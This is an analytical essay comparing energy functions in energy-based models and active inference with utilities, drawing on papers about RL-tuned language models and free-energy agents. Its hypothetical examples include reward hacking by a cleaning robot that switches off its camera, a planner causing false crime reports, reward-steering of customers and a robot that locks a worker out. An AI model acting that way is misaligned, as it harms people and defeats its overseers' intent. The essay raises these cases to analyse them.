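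Measurements from Extropic, a company in Massachusetts, show how loosely an energy function can match physical energy. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026, *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*) built small transistor circuits whose voltages fluctuate with an adjustable bell-shaped distribution. In equilibrium, this distribution would depend only on the circuit's capacitances, which are fixed once the chip is made. The researchers therefore use control voltages to drive the circuit out of equilibrium, as if its parts were at different temperatures. One can still write the resulting distribution as exp(−E) for some function E, but this E is no longer simply the electrical energy stored in the circuit. From their measurements, the researchers estimate that the circuits could produce a random sample for about 15 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is very little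 by the standards of digital electronics but still several thousand times the thermal energy T at room temperature.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced a much larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 probabilistic bits, each flipping at random with odds that depend on 16 neighbours. The company says Z1 will use less than a watt and reach its first users in 2027, but the large energy savings it advertises are so far projections. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which presents a way of translating general random programs for such chips, cites simulations in which the chips use a ten-thousandth or even a millionth of the energy of graphics processors, but its own demonstrations all ran in software. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimated a more than hundredfold energy saving for a language model running partly on Z1 and partly on a conventional digital chip. In that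 design, averages over many random bits replace the ordinary numbers inside the network. The chip's energy function would then encode steps of arithmetic, and knowing it would tell us little about what the language model does with its text.

If the hardware matches a model's energy well, it can replace a long calculation with a physical process, and it may use less electricity. The match doesn't affect which states the energy function favours. An engineer could build a circuit with four states whose energies in joules are proportional to those of the four delivery routes. With one unit equal to the thermal energy at room temperature, the circuit would choose routes with the probabilities in the row for T = 1. An ordinary computer that looked up those probabilities and drew a random number would choose routes with the same probabilities. If someone gave the lowest energy to the route through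 the playground, either machine would usually send the robot that way. The circuit's energy would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules lower in its best state than in its worst, but this difference is irrelevant to the robot's battery and to the safety of anyone in its way.

Alex Kiefer, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the hardware matters much more than this. His paper *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that living things act from their own desires because their physical fluctuations directly drive their thinking. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations, so he thinks it can only simulate an agent, even if its program minimises a free energy. He sees reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, as a symptom of this lack of real motivation. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its reward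 depends on seeing no mess.

Kiefer may be right that a digital robot doesn't really want anything, but that doesn't determine what it will do. A thermodynamic chip with a low energy for "no mess in view" would also favour switching off the camera. Kiefer could reply that a chip with a goal programmed from outside isn't the kind of agent he means, since living things' motivation comes from their own dynamics. If so, matching a machine's physical energy to its energy function is not enough, and the chips that Extropic and Normal are developing would not settle the matter.

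## Energy in energy-based models: a way of writing down a probability

An energy-based model borrows the formula for the Boltzmann distribution and leaves the physics behind. The configuration x can be a photograph, a sentence or a planned movement of a robot arm, and E(x) is usually the output of a neural network. The model gives each configuration the probability

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z, as before, is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all configurations. The formula has no separate temperature, because one can divide the energies by it beforehand. If one configuration's energy is 1 lower than another's, it is about 2.72 times as likely, and if it is 2 lower, about 7.39 times.

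Researchers first used such energies in models of memory. A Hopfield network consists of units that each take the value +1 or −1, with connections of various strengths between them. Its energy is

E(x) = −½ Σ w_ij x_i x_j − Σ b_i x_i

where w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and b_i is unit i's own bias towards +1. Two units with a connection of strength 1 and no biases have an energy of −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. If the units take turns to adopt whichever value lowers the energy, the network settles into a pattern and stays there. In 1985, David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines, in which the units switch at random, with odds that depend on the change in energy. A Boltzmann machine made of the two units above has them in agreement about 88% of the time, as the formula predicts.

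*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) requires an energy-based model only to assign an energy to each configuration, not to define a probability distribution. To use the model, one fixes the observed variables, such as the pixels of a photograph, and looks for the values of the others, such as the label, that give the lowest energy. In slides for the tutorial, LeCun and colleagues explain why doing without probabilities is attractive. A probabilistic model has to give a low probability to every bad answer, and "there are too many bad answers", so the sum Z is very hard to compute. Today the name covers both models that people search for low energies and models that define a probability distribution.

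### Every distribution has an energy

Take any distribution p that gives every configuration a probability above zero, and define

E(x) = −log p(x)

If E(x) = −log p(x), then exp(−E(x)) = p(x). These probabilities add up to one, so the normalising constant Z is 1 and the formula returns the original distribution. It doesn't matter where the distribution came from. If a forecaster gives tomorrow a 30% chance of rain, rain has an energy of 1.20 and dry weather has an energy of 0.36. Each face of a fair die has an energy of log 6, or 1.79. The only difficulty is that an impossible outcome would need infinite energy.

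A die therefore has an energy function without having any goals, and so does a nearly perfect utility maximiser. Suppose a delivery robot takes the best of its four routes except for a one-in-a-million chance of taking each of the others. The best route has an energy of about 0.000003, and the others each have an energy of about 13.8. If "energy" means what it means in this formula, knowing that a system has an energy function tells us nothing about what kind of agent it is. An AI described as having "only some form of energy" could then have no goals, like the die, or be a nearly perfect utility maximiser.

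The same distribution can also have several quite different energy functions. Dai and Du describe a form they call a residual energy-based model, which starts from a base distribution p₀ and uses the energy to reweight it:

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z

Suppose it rains on 20% of days in an average year, and the forecaster uses that as the base. The energy now measures only how the forecast for tomorrow differs from an average day, so rain has energy −log(0.3/0.2) = −0.41 and dry weather has energy −log(0.7/0.8) = 0.13. Using the base changes rain from the higher-energy outcome to the lower-energy one, although the forecast is still a 30% chance of rain.

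### Classifiers and language models

An ordinary image classifier becomes an energy-based model if we reverse the sign of its scores. Suppose it gives a photograph scores of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The last step of most classifiers, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. This is the formula above with energies of −3, −1 and 0. "Cat" has the lowest energy because the photograph looks like a cat, which is no reason to think the classifier prefers cats.

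A language model uses a softmax to choose each token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* treats this softmax as an energy-based model and looks for discrepancies between energy values as the model writes. These discrepancies correlate with factual errors, so the energies are useful for checking the model's output. They don't measure what anyone wants the text to say.

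A whole text also has an energy. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so its energy is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½, the sentence has a probability of 1/16 and an energy of 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.77.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) also worked in the other direction in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, starting from an energy for whole texts and deriving the next-token scores that would give the same distribution. An autoregressive model generates a sequence piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. The score of a token has to reflect everything that could follow it.

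The delivery robot's routes, with energies of −10, −9, −5 and 0, show how this works. Suppose each route consists of two turns: left-left for the first route, left-right for the second, right-left for the third and right-right for the fourth. A robot that draws one turn at a time can match the Boltzmann distribution over whole routes if it scores each opening turn by the routes that the turn leaves open:

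left: log(e¹⁰ + e⁹) = 10.31

right: log(e⁵ + e⁰) = 5.01

The softmax of these two scores gives "left" a probability of 0.995. After turning left, the robot turns left again with probability 0.731. The product, 0.727, is the first route's probability in the Boltzmann distribution at T = 1.

Blondel and colleagues prove that this conversion is exact and reversible as long as the scoring functions can take any form. Converting a language model into an energy for whole texts takes little compute. The reverse conversion requires a sum over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. A real network has to approximate these sums. If none of its scores is off by more than ε and no text is longer than T tokens, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on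 artificial languages small enough to compute Z exactly. Both reached the same minimum error, and their errors were close throughout training.

The equivalence doesn't show that the two are equally easy to learn. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that an autoregressive network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the preceding text alone. Dai and Du add that even a simple energy can produce very complicated sums, and that one generally can't recover the simple energy from the trained network.

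Blondel and colleagues think their result partly explains how a model that predicts one token at a time can plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, the 10.31 for turning left would be a "soft value", an estimate of how well things can go from there. A language model that computes such values need not be pursuing anything. If the energies record how often past drivers took each route, the 10.31 reflects how many drivers began with a left turn, and a model would need that number just to predict what drivers do.

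### When a reward becomes an energy

In some language models the energy really does come from a measure of what somebody wants. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward r(x) for each reply x. They also penalise the model for moving away from its original distribution π₀, since a model trained on reward alone may stop producing sensible text. For a given prompt, the training looks for the distribution π that maximises

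J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

The algebra that gave the Boltzmann distribution for a system in a heat bath, now with the original model as the base distribution, then gives

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best π is π*. The energy that reweights the original model is −r(x)/λ, which is the reward with its sign and scale changed. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this follows from the objective, whichever training algorithm the developers use.

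For example, suppose a customer asks an assistant when a parcel will arrive. The assistant can apologise without answering, give the date, or give the date and explain how to change it.

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Ideal at λ = 1 | Ideal at λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Date | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Date and explanation | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

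At λ = 1 the most probable reply is the plain date, even though the fuller reply has the higher reward, because the original model rarely gave the fuller one. With a weaker penalty, the reward has more influence. These are the ideal probabilities, and a trained model's may be higher or lower. Nobody can sample directly from the ideal distribution, because that would require comparing all possible replies, so Blondel and colleagues describe this stage of training as fitting an autoregressive model to an energy-based one.

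The tuned assistant is not an example of what Leventov calls "pure" reinforcement learning, because its KL penalty acts as an entropy term. If the original model gave all n replies the same probability, KL(π ‖ π₀) would equal log n − H(π), so penalising it would be the same as rewarding entropy. But the assistant's energy is a reward that developers chose, so it is hard to see how having an energy could distinguish an agent from a reward-driven one. Any difference would come from the penalty, which designers can add to any utility.

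### What one can change without changing the behaviour

A robot that always takes the best route uses only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves its choice alone. If it also has to rank gambles, the only safe changes are the two that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows, a positive scale and an added constant. A robot that draws its route from a Boltzmann distribution at a fixed temperature is more sensitive still. Suppose two energy functions E and E′ give the same probabilities at T = 1. Then for every route x,

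exp(−E(x)) / Z = exp(−E′(x)) / Z′

and taking logarithms gives E′(x) − E(x) = log Z − log Z′, which is the same number for every route. An added constant is therefore the only change that leaves the probabilities as they were.

The four routes show all this at once. The third column compares the robot's risky shortcut with the third route.

| Energies | Lowest energy | Shortcut or third route, by average | Sampler's probabilities for first and second routes |
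|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −9, −5, 0 | First route | Tie | 0.727 and 0.268 |
| Add 3 to each | First route | Tie | 0.727 and 0.268 |
| Double each | First route | Tie | 0.881 and 0.119 |
| −100, −81, −25, 0 | First route | Shortcut | Almost 1 and almost 0 |

Doubling the energies does not change the minimiser's choices, even when it has to rank gambles, but it raises the sampler's odds of taking the first route over the second from 2.72:1 to 7.39:1.

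An energy that defines a probability therefore has a fixed unit, which a utility lacks, but this does not show that energies and utilities are different in kind. Doubling the energies has the same effect as halving the temperature, so probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 could come from a robot with energies of −20 and −18 at T = 1, or from one with energies of −10 and −9 at T = ½. The extra information is about how strictly the robot favours better routes, which is part of its decision rule. In the parcel example λ is the temperature, so developers who doubled both the rewards and λ would be aiming for the same model.

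Adding the same amount to the scores of all possible next tokens leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the overall level of the scores can carry other information. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this freedom to define an energy inside an ordinary autoregressive network. On two language tasks and one vision task, this made the output more coherent and reduced the trouble such models have continuing their own output after being trained to continue real data.

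For the tuned assistant, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 for the replies about the parcel would lead to the same replies as 0, 1 and 2. We therefore can't tell from the replies whether the developers gave higher rewards for questions about parcels than for questions about refunds. This would matter if the assistant could influence which questions it got, because an agent that maximised its total reward would then steer customers towards the topic with higher rewards.

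### Likely or wanted

According to Dai and Du, low energy can correspond to plausible observations, compatible representations or desirable outcomes. All three go into the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't show which one a given energy measures. The abstract of the NeurIPS tutorial *Energy-Based Models* describes training as giving "desired" configurations lower energies than undesired ones. But its applications include biological sequence analysis and image segmentation, where the desired configuration is the correct answer. A biologist who trains a model to recognise a harmful gene wants the correct label even when it reports that the unwanted gene is present.

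Suppose a city fits an energy-based model to 1,000 crime reports. Using −log p as the energy gives:

| Crime | Reports | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle theft | 600 | 0.51 |
| Burglary | 300 | 1.20 |
| Assault | 90 | 2.41 |
| Arson | 10 | 4.61 |

Bicycle theft has the lowest energy because it is common. If a clerk finds a report with the type of crime missing, a program that minimises the energy will fill in "bicycle theft". That is a sensible guess, and making it does not cause more thefts. An auditor could use the same function to find unusual reports by looking for high energies. If a programmer connected the function to a planner that could act in the city and searched for actions leading to low-energy reports, the planner would cause more bicycle thefts or, if it were easier, false reports of them. The clerk, the auditor and the planner would all be using the same numbers. If the council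 wanted an energy that measured how bad each crime is, it would need other data, because a count of reports contains no information about the harm that arson does.

The tuned assistant is harder to classify because its energy combines likelihood and reward. Written without a base distribution, the energy is −log π₀(x) − r(x)/λ. At λ = 1, this is 0.51 for the apology, 0.20 for the date and 0.30 for the fuller reply. Other developers could start with a model that gave the three replies equal probabilities and choose rewards of −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30. Their ideal model would have exactly the same probabilities, but their rewards slightly favour the plain date, whereas the original rewards strongly favour the fuller reply. Someone who knew every probability of the finished model therefore couldn't work out which reply its developers preferred.

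A similar ambiguity affects Tan and Hong's analysis of models that revise their own answers. They assume that the reward for a revision is the improvement in the answer's quality, h. They also assume that the original model moves between any two answers at rates that reflect how common each is in the data. Repeated revision then brings the answers closer to a distribution that favours low values of

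V(s) = −h(s)/β − log p_data(s) − log Z(s)

where s is an answer, p_data(s) is its frequency in the data, and β is the strength of the penalty, called λ above. Tan and Hong say that a lower V usually reflects better performance. But V also falls when an answer is common. With β = 1 and the last term equal, an answer that is 100 times as common as another has a lower V unless the rarer one is at least 4.6 units better. A model could therefore move steadily downhill in V towards a popular mistake.

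Planners often add the two kinds of energy deliberately. Dai and Du describe combining an energy for plausible robot trajectories with energies for the destination and for obstacles. This makes sense if the robot controls everything the trajectory describes. If some of it depends on chance, minimising the sum can amount to picking favourable chance outcomes as if the robot controlled them.

Suppose roadworks close the delivery robot's first route. It can take the second route, with a certain utility of 9, or the shortcut, which gives 10 half the time and 0 the other half. For each combination of a route and an outcome, the energy is

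−log P(outcome | route) − u(outcome)

The energy is −9 for the second route and 0.69 − 10 = −9.31 for the shortcut with a good outcome. The planner takes the shortcut because −9.31 is the lowest energy available, even though the shortcut's average utility is 5 and the second route would give 9 for certain.

Halving the utilities would make the same planner take the second route, whose energy would be −4.5, against −4.31 for the lucky shortcut. An agent that maximised expected utility would take the second route either way. The planner's choice depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities because the likelihood term has a fixed unit. Dai and Du warn that separately trained energies have no common scale, and that someone has to choose their weights when combining them.

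## Variational free energy: a score for beliefs, and where preferences enter

An active inference agent revises its beliefs to lower its variational free energy, which scores those beliefs against an observation. Suppose the agent has observed o but can't see the state of the world, s, that produced it. The agent's model gives each combination a probability p(o, s), and its beliefs are a distribution q over the possible states. The variational free energy of q is

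F(q) = Σ q(s) [log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

By the rules of probability, p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o). Here p(s | o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes after the observation. Substituting this gives

F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

Only the KL divergence depends on q, so F is lowest when q equals the posterior. F then equals −log p(o), the "surprise" of the observation, which is high if the observation has a low probability under the model.

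Suppose someone wakes up to a wet street and wonders whether it rained. They think it rains on 30% of nights, and that the street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones, when the street cleaners have been. Rain with a wet street then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and a dry night with a wet street has 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of a wet street is 0.41, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.27/0.41, or 0.659. If they put the chance of rain at 0.5 instead, the free energy is

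F = 0.5 log(0.5/0.27) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.14) = 0.945

The posterior has the minimum, −log 0.41 = 0.892. The difference of 0.053 is the KL divergence from the even belief to the posterior.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply directly here. F is useful when the state has so many possible values that summing over them to get p(o) would take too long, because an agent can estimate F for a candidate q without knowing p(o). To save more time, designers often restrict q to a simple family of distributions, but the best member of that family may differ from the posterior.

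In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues also write F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence from q to the prior, and accuracy is the average log-probability of the observation under q. Being certain that it rained makes the wet street highly probable (an accuracy of −0.11) but is far from the prior (a complexity of 1.20), so F is 1.31. The posterior has an accuracy of −0.62 and a complexity of 0.27, so its F is 0.89.

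### How far the likeness to physics goes

The formula has the form of the Helmholtz free energy, U − TS, if we set the temperature to 1 and give each state the energy E(s) = −log p(o, s). When the street is wet, rain has an energy of 1.309 and a dry night has an energy of 1.966.

| Belief in rain | Average energy, U | Entropy, S | F = U − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the prior) | 1.769 | 0.611 | 1.158 |
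| 0.5 | 1.638 | 0.693 | 0.945 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 1.534 | 0.642 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 1.309 | 0 | 1.309 |

Certainty has the lowest average energy of the four but the highest free energy, because it has no entropy. The partition function is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, which is the probability of the observation. The posterior is therefore the Boltzmann distribution for these energies, and everything we proved about that distribution also holds for the posterior.

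The physics does not carry over in the same way. F is not measured in joules, there is no heat bath, and the temperature is 1 only because Bayes' rule gives the prior and the evidence equal weight. Nothing forces F to fall, since someone can keep believing that the chance of rain was 0.5 without breaking any law of physics.

Supporters of the free energy principle would say that this misses its point. Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends it as mathematics comparable to the principle of stationary action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion that they then test against real systems. On this account, the states inside a bounded system, such as the chemistry of a cell, encode beliefs about the states outside it, and the system's ordinary physical motion amounts to updating those beliefs. The free energy is still not measured in joules, but saying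 that the cell lowers it would describe how the cell moves, rather than a goal it could fail to pursue.

If this is right, it gives a physical basis for inference, but Leventov himself doubts that it gives one for goals. He says the principle concerns a system's beliefs about the present and is not by itself a theory of agency. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, and he prefers to treat it as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. He does cite evidence that the connection may exist in nerve tissue, from an experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn to play the video game Pong within five minutes. But he leaves the origin of an agent's preferences as an assumption of the theory.

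### Lowering F leaves the street wet

While the observation is fixed, lowering F changes only the agent's beliefs. The person at the window can reach the lowest possible F by moving their belief from 0.5 to 0.659, but this doesn't change how wet the street is.

An agent that can act can also lower F by making its next observation less surprising. Under the model above, a dry street has a surprise of −log 0.59 = 0.53, and a wet one has 0.89. An agent that acted to reduce surprise would dry the street, but only because dry streets are more common, just as the planner in the previous section caused bicycle thefts because they were common.

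Someone therefore has to specify which observations the agent prefers. Champion and colleagues complain that earlier papers on active inference often used the same symbol, P(o), for both the probability the model assigns to an observation and the strength of the agent's preference for it. They use a separate "target" distribution for preferences and stress that the score for plans is very different from variational free energy, despite the shared name.

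Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose criticisms Leventov was answering, argues that an agent needs different learning algorithms for changing its predictions to match the world and for changing the world to match its predictions. When a prediction fails, the observation shows what the prediction should have been, but when an action fails, nothing shows which action would have worked. Leventov replies that we can learn something by studying two coupled algorithms as a single system. That may be true, but a description of the combined system still needs a model of what will happen and a record of what the agent prefers.

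### Expected free energy

An active inference agent scores a plan a by its expected free energy, G(a). Let q(o | a) be the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and let C(o) be the distribution that encodes its preferences. One standard way to write the score is

G(a) = −Σ q(o | a) log C(o) − Σ q(o | a) KL(q(s | o, a) ‖ q(s | a))

The agent looks for the plan with the lowest G. The first sum is lower for plans that lead to preferred observations. The second is the expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation and its beliefs before.

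If we read log C(o) as the utility of o, the first sum is minus the expected utility. We can also turn any list of finite utilities into preferences by setting C(o) = exp(u(o))/Z. For the delivery robot, whose four routes have utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0, the preferences are the Boltzmann probabilities at T = 1. Their logarithms are −0.32, −1.32, −5.32 and −10.32, each 10.32 less than the original utility. Subtracting the same constant from every utility doesn't change the robot's choices, so without the information term it would be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

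This makes it hard to accept that active inference does without a utility in any strong sense. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses active inference for control and states that the approach "does not require an explicit reward function". Its model multiplies several probabilities, one of which encodes preferences, or "goals", for future observations. If we delete that factor, the future observations are unconstrained, and inferring the best actions just returns the probabilities the designer initially gave the actions.

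The information term is less of a difference than it might seem, because a utility maximiser can also have reason to seek information, though people often picture it as having no curiosity. Kuhn (2025) shows this in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, using a published simulation of a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a punishment of −1 in the other. The agent has two moves, can't leave an arm once it has entered, and can use its first move to look at a cue that shows where the reward is. According to the original report, an expected utility agent had no reason to look. But guessing is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and looking first is worth 1, so an agent that compares complete plans by expected utility looks at the cue.

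A maximiser of expected utility seeks information when it will help the agent get something else. The active inference agent also values information that has no further use. Suppose the robot can either take the first route for certain or enter a street where a signal sends half of all vehicles down the first route and half down the second. The average utility of the street is 9.5. The robot will also learn which way the signal sends it, and because the odds are even, that information is worth log 2, or 0.69. The total is 10.19, against 10 for the certain route, so the robot prefers the street with the signal.

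No utility function over the four routes can produce this choice. The robot prefers the first route to the second, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth condition it should also prefer the first route to an even mixture of the two. One could restore a utility function by counting what the robot learns as part of the outcome, but an outcome's utility would then depend on what the robot believed beforehand.

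The size of this departure from expected utility maximisation depends on how the designer scales the utilities. If we double them, the certain route scores 20 and the street scores 19 + 0.69, so the robot takes the certain route. Doubling the utilities never changes what an expected utility maximiser chooses, but it halves the weight that an active inference agent gives to curiosity relative to utility.

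### What the formal comparisons prove

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when such an agent picks the actions that maximise reward. They assume a finite number of states and steps, and an agent that already knows the rewards and the odds that each action leads to each state. The preferences are

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z

where R is the reward and β is 1 divided by the temperature. They prove that as the temperature goes to zero, the plans with the lowest expected free energy are all plans with the highest expected reward. When several plans tie for the highest reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most varied. If two routes both had a utility of 10, for example, it would rather let the signal choose between them.

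The result also holds when the agent can't see the state directly, as long as its beliefs match the exact posterior. Practical systems only approximate the posterior, so how closely they maximise reward depends on how good the approximation is.

Looking several steps ahead requires another change. The standard method scores each fixed sequence of actions. Suppose a left turn takes the robot to a bridge and a tunnel, exactly one of which is open, with equal probability. Getting through is worth 10 and getting stuck is worth 0, while a right turn is worth 7 for certain. "Left, then bridge" and "left, then tunnel" each average 5, so a planner that compares fixed sequences turns right. But a robot that turned left could look at the bridge before choosing, and would get 10 every time.

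Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard method maximises reward when planning one step ahead, but not always when planning further. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, scores each action assuming the agent will choose well in whatever situation follows. At zero temperature, this version coincides with backward induction, the textbook method of planning from the last step to the first, so it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

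These theorems show how to set up an active inference agent to maximise reward, so having a free energy in its program doesn't prevent an agent from doing so. They don't show that every active inference agent maximises reward, since at an ordinary temperature the robot may still prefer the random signal.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, a method from reinforcement learning. Control as inference adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the agent's model, which records whether a step was "optimal". The probability that a step counts as optimal is exp(r), where r is the reward, so it is 1 for a reward of 0 and about 0.37 for a reward of −1. The agent then assumes that all its steps are optimal and infers its actions from that assumption.

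Such an agent could infer that it will be lucky, like the planner in the previous section that chose the shortcut by assuming a good outcome. Control as inference usually prevents this by requiring the agent's forecast to follow its model of how the world responds to actions. The agent can then make success more likely only by changing what it does.

Control as inference and active inference both favour actions with a high expected reward. Millidge and colleagues attribute the differences between them to where each puts the reward. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the reward as a separate variable. Active inference, in the form they study, builds the reward into the model's prior over observations, which biases the model towards predicting what the agent wants. This gives the active inference objective an information gain term that control as inference lacks.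 Control as inference explores only through randomness in the agent's actions.

They then moved the bias from the prior to the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of each observation in each state. For problems where the agent can see the state, the resulting objective was exactly that of control as inference. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts instead from optimal control with incomplete observations and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge concludes that active inference is effectively control as inference with a nonstandard objective. Reinforcement learning researchers developed control as inference expressly to pursue reward.

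Published papers contain four formulas for the expected free energy, including the information gain formula above. Another adds the KL divergence between forecast states and preferred states to the "ambiguity" of a plan, which is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Champion and colleagues show that the four formulas form two pairs of equal formulas, but one pair can give higher values than the other.

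Linking the pairs requires the agent's preferences to be compatible with its sensors. Suppose a lamp is either red or green, and a sensor reports its colour correctly 60% of the time. An agent might prefer to see "green" 80% of the time, but even a lamp that was always green would produce that reading only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred probabilities of the lamp's colours gives 2 for green and −1 for red, which aren't valid probabilities. An agent can still plan with either kind of preference, but its designer can't assume that the formulas are interchangeable.

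Champion and colleagues also found a gap in the justification for the information term. The ambiguity formula follows from the assumption that an agent will reach its preferred states, but they say nobody has yet given a rigorous derivation of the information gain formula as a definition. Friston and colleagues have shown from physics that all four formulas agree, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations, where an observation reveals the state with little or no loss and the ambiguity is close to zero. The physical argument therefore gives the theory the weakest support in noisy conditions, where an agent most needs to resolve ambiguity.

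### Why defenders think the difference matters

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) gives three reasons to prefer active inference to ordinary reinforcement learning. Active inference balances exploring against using what the agent already knows, without a special bonus for exploration. It makes the agent's goals an explicit part of the world model, which should make decisions safer and easier to explain. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets certain assumptions could also, in theory, be rewritten as active inference.

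The built-in exploration is convenient, perhaps considerably so, because designers of reinforcement learning agents often have to devise exploration bonuses by trial and error. But the designer of an active inference agent still decides how much it explores by choosing how sharply peaked its preferences are.

Explicit goals are useful when people can read them. A person can easily check a preference distribution over four delivery routes. In larger systems, a neural network learns the states, and Champion and colleagues warn that these may be so tangled that designers find it hard to specify preferences over them. Preferences over observations are easier to write down, but an agent can satisfy them by manipulating what it observes, like the cleaning robot that switches off its camera.

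Universality is poor evidence that the two kinds of agent differ, because if we can rewrite a reward maximiser as an active inference agent, a system can be both. The rewriting depends on which preferences we allow. In one of Kuhn's examples, a paraglider chooses between a 60% chance of reaching a 1 km peak and a 40% chance of reaching a 1.5 km peak, and gets nothing on failure. If the preferences are exp(height)/Z, an active inference agent is indifferent, because both climbs have the same average height and the same entropy. A cautious maximiser whose utility rises ever more slowly with height prefers the safer climb. An active inference agent could match this only if its preferences used the cautious utility instead of the height, and Kuhn doubts that such personal utilities fit the physicalist philosophy behind active inference.

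A different defence is that active inference describes living things better. Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that moves to a warm spot when cold and to a cool spot when hot. He finds it natural to say that the lizard maximises a reward that depends on temperature, and confusing to say that it predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Leventov replies that neither description should be preferred from the start, and that researchers should find out which predicts the lizard's behaviour better. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which people explored deliberately and kept their options open, as we would expect from the information term. They also acknowledge that exploring generally brings more reward in the long run, so this behaviour alone can't show that people value information for its own sake.

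Goals may be beliefs about the future, as Leventov holds, but they don't respond to evidence as ordinary beliefs do. If the robot is still in traffic at 12:05, it would revise an ordinary belief that it will reach the depot by noon. Its preference for arriving by noon has to survive the failure, or it would have no reason to hurry the next day. A distribution that the agent holds fixed while changing the world to fit it guides its actions in the same way as a utility.

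The distinction would matter more if the agent revised its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues mention that an active inference agent can update C as it learns. If the robot did this by counting how often it arrived late or on time, a month of heavy traffic would teach it to prefer being late, whereas an agent with a fixed utility would still try to arrive by noon.

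## When an energy function describes goals and when it describes only a mechanism

The domain of a function is the set of things it assigns numbers to. A utility in the sense that worries people assigns numbers to outcomes in the world, but an energy function can have almost any domain, and the same formula can serve for several. Take three variables that are each +1 or −1, with the energy

E(x) = −x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

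The energy is −3 when x₁ and x₂ agree and x₃ differs from both, and 1 in every other case. Suppose three crates are each in either the left room (+1) or the right room (−1) of a warehouse. Crates 1 and 2 contain food and crate 3 contains pesticide, so the energy is low when the food is together and the pesticide is in the other room.

This formula is also the energy of a Hopfield network, a type of memory network, with three units and connections of strength 1, −1 and −1. Such a network can store what an inspector saw last week, when the food was on the left and the pesticide on the right. If someone gives it a damaged record with all three crates on the left, the energy is 1. Switching the third unit lowers the energy to −3, and the network settles there. It has recalled the inspection correctly without moving any crates.

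A puzzle solver could also use this energy function. Someone asks where the crates should go, and the program tries the eight combinations and prints one with an energy of −3. People may act on the answer, but the program doesn't predict whether they will, and its output doesn't depend on the warehouse's current condition.

A robot could use the formula to plan. For each sequence of actions a, it predicts the resulting arrangement x(a), then looks for the sequence with the lowest E(x(a)). If the pesticide is next to the food, the robot moves it. If a worker moves it back every evening, the robot moves it again every morning. And if the robot can predict what the worker will do and knows how to lock a door, it may find that locking the worker out gives the lowest energy.

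Calling −E a utility would not change what any of the three machines does. The memory network would be maximising the utility of its own internal state, but it still wouldn't touch a crate, and the robot would still lock the same door. Changing the domain of E from memory units to predicted crates does change behaviour, because it turns a system that stores memories into one that locks people out of rooms.

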